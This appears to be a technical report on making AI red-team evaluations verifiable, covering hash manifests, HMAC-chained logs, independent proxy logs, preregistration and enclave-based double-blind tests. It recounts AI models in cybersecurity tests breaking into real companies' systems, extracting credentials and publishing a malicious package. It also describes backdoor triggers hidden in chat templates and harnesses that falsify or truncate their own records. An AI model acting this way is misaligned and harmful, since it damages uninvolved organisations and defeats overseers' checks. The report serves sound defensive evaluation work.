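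Su and colleagues also asked GPT-5-nano directly to look for signs that an output came from a system that departed from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of the unaltered system's outputs, 52.6% of those with the altered prompt and 51.2% of those with altered dependencies. This is better evidence that the judge could not detect the changes, though the test used the same judge as before. A more capable model might do better, but only where the outputs carry some trace of the change.

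### Coverage

Hash comparison rejected every altered system in DIB-Bench and accepted every unaltered one. This follows from the design. Each alteration changed a component in the manifest, so its hash had to differ. Su and colleagues say so themselves and ran a separate check on Qwen2.5-7B, with two changes outside the manifest and two harmless changes inside it:

| Change | In the manifest | Outputs that changed | Hash comparison |
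|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 0.7 | No | 33.3% | Accepted |
| Instruction inserted through the chat template | No | 77.5% | Accepted |
| System prompt reworded with the same meaning | Yes | 0% | Rejected |
| Minor update to a dependency | Yes | 0% | Rejected |

The chat template is the pattern that software uses to combine the system prompt and the user's messages into one text for the model. When Su and colleagues moved the hidden trigger from the system prompt to the template, the manifest still matched and the answers to ordinary tasks stayed the same, so neither check caught the change, even though 86.2% of outputs on the trigger prompts were harmful. Adding the template's hash to the manifest would expose the change, as would hashing the complete text that the model receives.

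A manifest's coverage is the set of components it hashes. Two evaluators can both report that "all hashes matched" even if one hashed six components and the other hashed two. Su and colleagues recommend that reports list the hashed components, state how the evaluator obtained each hash, and describe which behaviours the test prompts cover.

A manifest that covers more components produces more harmless mismatches. A hash can show that the system prompt was corrected, but not whether the correction matters. In the paper's example of an altered prompt, the prompt's hash changes from one starting with c23ca1 to one starting with f957c9 while the other five entries match, so the reviewer can compare two versions of the prompt instead of searching the whole system.

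The evaluator in the invented run can't hash the target's weights or chat template, just as it can't hash those of a remote judge model. Su and colleagues cite earlier research in which a commercial model's behaviour changed substantially within months while its name stayed the same. Fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions, offers a partial check. With 40 questions, it picked the right model out of three 76.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Fingerprinting can't detect a changed prompt or tool if the model stays the same.

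DIB-Bench doesn't test the case where an attacker can forge the manifest. Whoever controls the software that reports the hashes can alter the system and report the old values, and the comparison will still pass.

### Finding the runs that a fault affected

Manifests also help an evaluator find the runs that a fault in the instrument may have affected. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example has 60 manifests on file when the scorer's developers announce that release 2.3 misjudges replies in Spanish. A search for that release finds 14 runs. The evaluator can rescore the saved transcripts from those runs with a corrected version and leave the other 46 alone. The evaluator would have to treat any run without a scorer entry as possibly affected.

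Two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began looking for similar events in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six runs, grouped into three incidents, in which a model had broken into real organisations' systems.

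All six runs took place in, or in contact with, a test environment belonging to Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew it was open until the review. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name online, and extracted passwords and other credentials. It also gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

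Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review was incomplete because the AI agent used to search for transcripts missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. A first scan checked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

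A reliable network entry for every run would have let Anthropic start its search with the runs that had an open connection. But the entry would have to record the result of the harness's own connection test. If the manifest had only repeated the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, its hashes and signature would still have been valid, and the search would have found nothing. Even a real test can miss an open route, because a failed connection to one address, as in the invented manifest, does not rule out others. Anthropic says that somebody should have checked every route before the tests began.

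Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to contain instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment that may be false.

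Before the incidents, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. Sampling is likely to miss events this rare. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts has less than a 10% chance of including an incident. Checking the network setting can reveal the problem in any run with the faulty configuration, because the connection is open whether or not the model uses it.

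Internet access can also affect scores, because a model may look up the solution, as GPT-5 did in some Cybench tasks. Runs with and without access are therefore not the same test.

### The shared fault at Irregular

Irregular also tests models for Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Those models, too, had been told they had no internet access. Meta also disclosed a break-in during an Irregular test.

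Irregular says all these disclosures concern "the same underlying issue", which came from a single evaluation scenario. But Anthropic says each of its three July incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the companies mean different things by "scenario". The matching company name explains only some of the incidents. In one that it doesn't explain, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it.

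The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told the outlet that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. The disagreement would be easier to settle if manifests included a scenario identifier and a tested network setting. Irregular could then count the runs that used the scenario with the matching name and, separately, the runs with an open connection.

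The name also shows how a test can change while its files stay the same. When Irregular designed the scenario, it believed that no real company used the name, but it points out that people register new domains all the time. If somebody registers a fictional target's name after the evaluator has approved the corpus, every hash will still match. Irregular therefore proposes to recheck its scenarios before each run. A manifest could include the date of the last check.

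The UK's AI Security Institute had a different problem in a test that began on 25 July. OpenAI says the institute deliberately opened the internet connection so the models could download tools. The prompt named the networks they were allowed to attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. The institute identified 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. A manifest for these runs would have correctly listed the connection as open, so a search for wrongly configured runs would not have found them.

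Customers of a testing company may need the same information as its staff. A commentary in SC Media recommends that they ask for a dated record of each run with the harness version, the network policy in effect, the permitted targets, and the model's safeguards. It also suggests that contracts require the tester to report a serious fault in any configuration the customer's runs used, even if the fault was found during another customer's test. The contract would also let the customer ask which of its past runs the fault affected. The commentary warns that affected runs are difficult to identify later because logs expire and configurations change without a lasting record of which runs used them.

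## Protecting the record of the run

The transcript hash in a run manifest protects the record only after the run has ended. In the hypothetical run, the harness computed that hash at 11:02, so if a member of the product team had edited the transcript at 10:30, the manifest would match the edited version. A chained log protects each entry from the moment the harness writes it.

### How a chained log works

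For every entry, the harness computes an HMAC that covers the entry's sequence number, its content and the previous entry's HMAC:

Tᵢ = HMAC(K, i || mᵢ || Tᵢ₋₁)

Here i is the sequence number, mᵢ is the content, K is the secret key and T₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose a log has three entries, where entry 1 records a refused attack, entry 2 a successful one and entry 3 another refusal. A member of the product team who can write to the log but doesn't have the key wants to hide the success in entry 2.

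- **Editing entry 2.** The verifier recomputes the HMAC from the new content and gets a value different from T₂. Replacing T₂ with another value doesn't help, because nobody can compute the right one without the key. It would also break entry 3, whose HMAC covers the old T₂.
- **Deleting entry 2.** The sequence numbers jump from 1 to 3. Renumbering entry 3 as 2 fails because T₃ covers both the number 3 and the missing T₂.
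- **Moving entry 2 to the end.** The numbers now run 1, 3, 2. The verifier computes the HMAC of entry 3 with T₁ as the previous value, although the harness used T₂, so the result doesn't match.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that controls which tools an AI agent may use, includes a program that finds the first break in such a chain. The program reports whether the break is a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor or altered content.

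The chain in *aiAuthZ* uses plain hashes, so anyone who can write to the log can edit entry 2 and then recompute every later hash. To prevent this, the biosecurity screening software in *BioFirewall* (2026) has an option to use a key. As with the corpus, a key does not protect against someone who controls the machine that uses it.

Red-team transcripts can contain dangerous instructions or personal data that the evaluator later has to delete. *aiAuthZ* allows this by chaining hashes of the content and storing the encrypted content separately. The chain still verifies after the operator erases the text, but nobody can then check whether the scorer judged the erased reply correctly.

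### Deleting the end of the log

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* reports a test of an HMAC chain against five kinds of tampering:

- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting a middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing an HMAC with random characters
- forging the first entry's HMAC and copying the forged value into the second entry

The test applied each method 100 times to logs of ten entries, and the verifier detected all 500 attempts. This result is expected from the construction, because each method leaves at least one entry with the wrong HMAC, and an attacker without the key has a one in 2²⁵⁶ chance of guessing the correct one. The test therefore mainly shows that the programmer implemented the chain properly. Repeating a method 100 times adds little, because the same comparison fails each time.

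None of the five methods removed entries from the end. The first seven entries of a ten-entry log are still a valid chain, because their HMACs do not depend on later entries. *BioFirewall* notes that a shortened log is therefore indistinguishable from one that was always short. Suppose 12 of the 48 successes in the invented run came in the last 40 attempts. Deleting those 40 entries would leave 36 successes in 360 attempts, or 10.0%, and every remaining HMAC would still be correct.

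To detect the deletion, the verifier needs the final HMAC or the number of entries, stored where the attacker cannot change it. A signed manifest with an item count of 400 would show that a log of 360 attempts is incomplete. The harness should also write a closing entry that gives the total and the reason for stopping. Otherwise a log from a crashed run looks the same as one that somebody cut short.

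### Timestamps and public logs

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, points out that a chain does not stop an attacker from deleting the whole log or replacing it with a new chain. It proposes anchoring, which means regularly signing the latest value in the chain or sending it to a separate service. The interval between anchors determines how much recent history someone can remove unnoticed. The invented run made 400 attempts in 122 minutes, so an anchor every ten minutes would leave up to about 33 attempts exposed. For high-risk uses, *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action.

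A timestamping service is one kind of anchor. The harness sends it the latest hash, and the service adds the time, signs both and returns the result. Anyone can later verify that the hash existed at that time. Outsiders lack the HMAC key, so a log intended for them should use plain hashes and rely on the timestamps to prevent later rewriting.

A timestamp shows that a log existed by a given time, but not that it was written during the run. An evaluator could invent the log afterwards and still get a valid timestamp. Frequent timestamps during the run make this harder, because the evaluator would have to invent the entries as the run progressed. An evaluator could also get timestamps for two different logs and show only the better one, since a timestamping service need not publish what it signs.

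A transparency log is a public list that anyone can add to, but nobody can remove an entry from it unnoticed. If the evaluator submitted both versions under the same run identifier, readers could find both. These logs use the Merkle tree proofs that Laurie and colleagues describe for website certificates. The proofs stay small, and *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends such a log for AI systems that assess grant applications, with a trusted timestamp from before any dispute.

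The outside service can confirm only what it received. According to *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, a dishonest service could also sign conflicting versions for different readers. Detecting this requires either having the readers compare what they were given or using several independent services.

Some evaluation software already supports these steps. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* documents commands that use Sigstore to create signed statements about a finished run, with an optional receipt from a transparency service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that anchors agents' logs on a blockchain. The system protects the events that reach its recorder, but it explicitly does not aim for completeness because it cannot guarantee that all events get there.

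### Valid chains on false records

A hash chain shows that a record has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not that the record was true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by altering aider, a harness that lets a language model edit code, so that it falsified its own record while a hash chain covered that record. In 14 runs, the altered program left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never made, saying that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

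*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that sealing a record cannot fix omissions. If an agent does something forbidden and the harness does not record it, the signed entries and any copies of their hashes held elsewhere are the same as if the agent had behaved well, so checking them cannot distinguish the two cases. A single authentic entry can prove that an agent broke a rule, but to support the claim that it broke none, an evaluator needs an independent record that would have shown any violation.

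Harnesses can also omit parts of the record by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call (an instruction to run a command or use another tool) per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified program 28 times with GPT-5.5. In 19 runs, the record lacked tool calls that the model had made. In total, 37 of 412 calls (9.0%) were missing. The model had sent 21 of these alongside other calls, 14 had a setting that SWE-agent does not accept, and 2 remain unexplained.

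How often the records have gaps depends on the model. When Dai and colleagues compared SWE-agent's records with an independent log, they found misleading faults in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The comparison missed four of the 19 incomplete GPT-5.5 records. An evaluator who compared these models using SWE-agent's records would therefore have less complete evidence about some than about others. The records could also omit important calls. If SWE-agent refused a call that tried to read a forbidden file, its record would contain no trace of the attempt, which CheatBench would count as cheating.

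### Who can check a harness's record

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and one of these added a checksum. The other 13 had no such log.

A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to cite a file and line for each one. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no checkable record, so the count of zero is more reliable than the division into thirteen and three. No person checked the judgements on this property. Human annotators agreed with the first model on 26 of 33 judgements about other properties, just below the 80% standard that Dai and colleagues had set. The audit covers only frameworks with public source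 code, which excludes Claude Code.

Careful reading does not replace an independent record. Dai and colleagues made an altered copy of each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or adding one item, such as a model's reply or a tool's output. Readers saw one copy at a time and judged whether it had been altered. Each human verdict is the majority vote of three annotators.

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered copies called altered | Difference |
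|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine records as altered. Dai and colleagues had revised their method until another model, shown both copies side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one. Clumsier tampering might be easier to detect.

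Two of the models also judged whether the aider records, including the deliberately false ones, were faithful accounts. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the same 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude flagged all 14 records with the invented statement, perhaps because they contained no output from the supposed test. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, the same number as among the honest records.

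The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the software the agent was repairing, and named the fault in 74–91% of the main set of runs. But they overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. So a reader's correct explanation is poor evidence that the record is complete or true.

### A second log outside the harness

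A harness has to send messages to the model and act on its environment, for example by running commands. Dai and colleagues added a second log that records both. A proxy between the harness and the model saves every request and reply. Another monitor records every process that starts, every file that changes and each process's exit code, which shows whether the process reported success. Both write to a database table that allows new rows but no changes to existing ones. Each row is chained to the one before, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Another program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, which reveals any later edit.

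The comparison works as follows:

1. Split the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the content of one tool call, or one tool output.
2. Look in the record for every unit in the outside log. If one is missing, the harness omitted it.
3. Look in the outside log for every unit in the record. If one is missing there, the harness invented or rewrote it.
4. Ignore certain units that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message it sends back to the model.

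Each record format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, and the rest of the mechanism takes about 230 lines. The exceptions in the last step depend only on a unit's position in the record, not on its wording. The outside log needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks, though the version in the experiment used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. The proxy added about a millisecond per call.

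In the main test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the rules before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations:

| Alteration | Found |
|---|---|
| Invented unit | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten unit | 16 of 17 |
| Omitted unit | 29 of 30 |

The check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records for invented or rewritten content. It reported omissions in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, but those were the real gaps described above. The rules were strict enough to catch mismatched records, since the check flagged all 199 unaltered records from this and an earlier test when Dai and colleagues compared each with the log of a different task.

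In the earlier test, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records from runs with DeepSeek when it used the exceptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance. It flagged only one after they had seen the records and added more exceptions. An evaluator who uses a new harness should therefore expect false alarms until the exceptions fit its format.

### Assumptions and failures of the second log

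The method assumes that the harness cannot write to the outside log or reach the model except through the proxy. Dai and colleagues enforced this in the main test with separate database permissions and a closed network whose only exit was the proxy. No outside connection that bypassed the proxy succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

It also assumes that the operator, who runs the machine with the outside log, is honest. An operator who rewrote that log could make it agree with a false record. The provider that hosts the model can supply a check, because it keeps its own copies of the model calls, which the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the main test, and each matched the outside log byte for byte. But in later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. Evaluators who run the model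 on their own machines have no provider copies to check against.

A harness can also give the model false test results. Dai and colleagues altered one so that it changed the output of a failed test to a pass before the output reached the model or the record. The proxy therefore saved the false output too. The exit code of the test process still showed the failure, and comparing it with the saved output revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed test to misreport. The comparison raised no alarm in 14 runs without misreporting.

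The last tool output of a run is harder to check, because the harness never sends it back to the model. The outside log has only the exit code of the process that produced it. The one rewrite missed in the main test was a change to a last tool output.

The comparison also accepts repeated material. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the outside log and had it try to add invented material to each of 100 records without being detected. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded. A dishonest harness in the invented run could therefore record 100 genuine refusals a second time as further attempts. This would lower the rate from 12.0% to 9.6% (48/500), though the manifest's item count would expose the extra attempts. A stricter rule that counts each genuine unit only once caught all 50 attempts in a second round,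 but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

The check for invented content doesn't cover the prompts in the harness's record. In a red-team run, the evaluator can check these prompts by comparing the requests the proxy saved with the hashed corpus. The scorer's verdicts need separate protection. If the scorer is a judge model that the harness reaches through the proxy, the outside log contains its answers. If the scorer is code inside the harness, the log contains the replies it judged, and the evaluator can score them again with an unmodified copy of the code.

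Dai and colleagues tested the method only on coding tasks of up to seven minutes. It should also suit red-team runs with a chatbot, because nearly everything of interest in those runs passes between the harness and the model, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### Invented runs and selected results

A complete and truthful record of one run does not show how many other runs there were. Yadav (2026), who reports tests of a chatbot memory system in *MemStrata*, warns that hashes and signatures do not stop a dishonest reporter from inventing a run, using known answers or selecting favourable outcomes. He recommends that third parties publish the manifest along with every request and reply, the judge's configuration and all failures.

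Choosing which run to report can change a result considerably. Suppose every prompt in the invented corpus has a 12% chance of success each time the scanner sends it. An evaluator who ran the test ten times and reported only the lowest rate would get about 9.5% on average, and the manifest, chain and timestamps of the reported run would all be genuine.

Preregistration makes this kind of selection easier to detect. Before the first run, the evaluator publishes a plan or deposits it with a trusted third party. For a red-team test, the plan should give the corpus hash, scanner digest, scorer version and threshold, the number of runs, and the rules for discarding a run. If the plan lists ten run identifiers and the report contains one result, readers know that nine are missing. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes records that would support this check. They list each planned assignment and its final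 status, state how many assignments the results cover, and let auditors see every attempt.

A plan should allow for failed runs. Dai and colleagues discarded four aider attempts because a download had failed before the harness started, but they kept the files and reported the replacements. Without a rule set in advance, an evaluator could call any run with an unwelcome result a technical failure.

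The plan can also set in advance how the result will be interpreted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the categories of harm, the rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the criteria for a decision. If a company commits to releasing a product only below a rate of 10% and the result is 12.0%, readers would notice if it then changed the limit to 15%.

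*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more than expensive ones, because researchers can easily try many versions until one gives the desired result. The paper is responding to some researchers' argument that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. It also asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and which models they tried, since they could otherwise find a favourable setup first and register it afterwards.

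*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues do not require it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, gives full credit only to reports that state whether the evaluators registered in advance which results would change their conclusion.

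Yadav tested four changes to his system against criteria registered in advance, and none met all of them. Revising the model's instructions, for instance, raised the number of correct answers from 490 to 493 out of 600, but failed outputs exceeded the registered limit. Without the criteria, he could have presented this change as a small improvement.

Preregistration depends on honest disclosure. An evaluator could run the test privately, register it afterwards and report the result they already knew, or invent the registered runs entirely. The model provider's records of calls to the model could expose either, if the evaluator used an account the provider can identify. If the model runs on the evaluator's own machines, proof that a run took place has to come from another source, such as a processor that signs the result.

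## Proving a run to outsiders when the corpus and the model are secret

The evaluator in the invented run can't hash the target's weights. The developer can hash them, but could report the hash of one model and run another. A regulator or customer who wanted to repeat the run would need both the weights and the corpus, whose owners have good reasons to keep them secret.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. P_M is the information the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. The problem exists if both overlaps contain something:

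P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The model's version can fall in the first overlap. The evaluator needs to know which version it tested, because a company could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more useful one, but the owner may prefer to keep the version vague. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about the model. A hash of the weights would work if someone both sides trust computes it.

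The evaluator also needs to keep the corpus secret from the developer, but testing the model through the developer's own service gives the developer every prompt in readable form. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, and not on the fully held-out one. Developers can promise not to log prompts, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that prompts could still leak into training data by accident. They know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

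### How a processor proves what it loaded

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor shields from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud company that copied the memory would get unreadable data.

The manufacturer also burns secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Remote attestation uses this key to prove to somebody elsewhere what the enclave has loaded. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The processor signs the hashes, which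 engineers call measurements.

Before sending any secrets, the recipient of the report makes three checks:

1. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
2. The report contains a random number that the recipient has just sent, which rules out an old report.
3. The measurements match those of the software the recipient expects.

For the third check, the recipient needs to know which measurements to expect. If the software is open source and its builds are reproducible, the recipient can build it and compute the measurements, or rely on somebody independent who has done so. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup. The recipient encrypts the secrets with that key, so a dishonest host cannot show a genuine report and then read them.

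Attestation can't make bad software safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, where an administrator could change the program after the processor signed the report. The software must therefore leave out such features.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could stop a model from tampering with its own test, because tampering would change the hash and the machine would halt. Measuring the software only at startup would not achieve this, and according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens once, when the workload starts. The enclave would therefore have to measure its software again during the run, and an agent inside it would still need a separate scorer.

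### Attestable Audits step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a protocol that uses an enclave to solve the mutual privacy problem. The team, from the University of Cambridge, assumes that the developer shares its weights with nobody and that the auditor shares its test code and data only with a regulator. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the corpus.
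2. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a key pair.
3. The processor signs a report on the image and the enclave's public key.
4. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the code and corpus.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes what it has received, then runs the test inside a sandbox.
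6. The test code outputs a single overall result, and the processor signs a statement that binds the hashes to it.
7. The enclave publishes the statement in a transparency log.

Schnabl and colleagues write an attestation as:

A = (d, PCR, σ)

PCR stands for the measurements of the image, d for any data the enclave adds, and σ for the signature over both. In step 3, d is the public key. In step 6, it contains the hashes of the model, test code and corpus, together with the result.

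The sandbox in step 5 is necessary because neither side has seen the other's material. Without it, malicious code supplied with the model or the test could interfere with the program that computes the hashes. Limiting the output to one number also protects both owners, since a test program free to output anything could copy out the weights.

For the invented run, the statement would be that a model with a certain hash had 48 successes in 400 attempts on a corpus with a certain hash. An outsider could verify this without seeing the model or the corpus. The regulator, who has the corpus, could compute its hash and confirm that the developer used the agreed prompts. The statement could also cover the chat template and safety filters if they were part of what the enclave loaded. If the commercial product has further filters on other servers, the tested system would still differ from the product.

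A customer also wants to know that the model answering questions today is the one that was tested. In a further protocol, the developer loads the model into a new enclave, which checks the model's hash against the published statement and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the prompt and the test result. A customer who got a harmful answer could show the regulator that it came from a model that had passed the test.

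The protocol doesn't prevent selective reporting. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model, so it doesn't cover a host that runs the test ten times and lets only the best result reach the log. Preregistering the number of runs would reveal that results were missing.

### The prototype and its cost

Schnabl and colleagues built the protocol on Nitro Enclaves, an AWS cloud service that supports only ordinary processors (CPUs). To fit the available memory, they used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with each parameter stored in 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge (MMLU), summarising, and toxic answers (ToxicChat). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model outside an enclave and a 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for running language models.

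| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 4 CPU cores | No enclave, 8 CPU cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. A run of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

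In the paper's table, the enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 for GPU inference. The 21.7 times given in the paper's introduction and conclusion matches the $2.61 for four ordinary CPU cores without an enclave, so it measures the cost of using a CPU instead of a GPU. The enclave multiplies the CPU cost by 2.2, mainly because it needs a machine at twice the hourly price. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower.

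For a small test, even the higher ratio adds only a few dollars. Speed and memory are more serious obstacles, because they forced the team to test a 4-bit version of the model. In an optional first step of the protocol, an enclave makes this version and signs a statement that it came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues say this lets the developer convince others that testing the smaller version is a valid approximation. But the signature proves only where the smaller version came from. The two versions differed by 7.5 points in MMLU accuracy in the prototype, and nobody can tell from the signature whether their refusals also differ.

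### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August 2026 that Google DeepMind had run a test with a proprietary model and confidential prompts in an enclave that used GPUs. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had rehearsed this kind of test two years earlier. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect.

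Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

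OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. The evaluation ran in an enclave on Google's cloud, using an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

Two users of an enclave may not both be able to read the program it runs. Trask and colleagues explain this difficulty with an old puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires can both read a short program that compares two numbers, check that an enclave has loaded it, and send in their balances. In a model test, however, the program itself may be secret, because the developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets.

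PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code. Another program confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave. The enclave runs nothing until each side has approved the other's code. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini's software uses Google's own functions as well as open-source ones, and replacing Google's would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or check it against the list, and it knew this when it accepted the arrangement. Trask and colleagues also report that outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

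Trask and colleagues say that an enclave's guarantees hold unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from it. Google also supplied code they could not read and checked the report they relied on. The pilot makes it much harder for Google to see the prompts by accident, but an evaluator who suspected Google of bad faith would still have to trust it in several places.

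Staff at AVERI decrypted the outputs and judged them outside the enclave, so the attestation could not cover the scoring. A regulator who accepted the attestation would still have to trust AVERI for the final rate.

The technical paper gives no scores and no attestation that a reader could verify. It calls the benchmark AIRR 1.0 in one place and attributes the hazard categories to AIRR 1.4 in another. Both may be correct if the prompts and the categories have separate version numbers, but a published hash of the prompts would have removed the doubt. People from all five partners wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment. The pilot demonstrated that such a test can be carried out with real secrets. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now delay these tests more than computing does.

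### Overheads on current GPUs

Trask and colleagues give an overhead below 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. In NVIDIA's own tests of its newer Blackwell GPUs, inference in an enclave ran at up to 98% of normal speed. Up to eight of these GPUs can also share an enclave, whereas Schnabl and colleagues had no multi-GPU support in 2025. They expected their system to have an overhead of perhaps five times on suitable GPUs, an estimate that now looks far too high for ordinary text generation.

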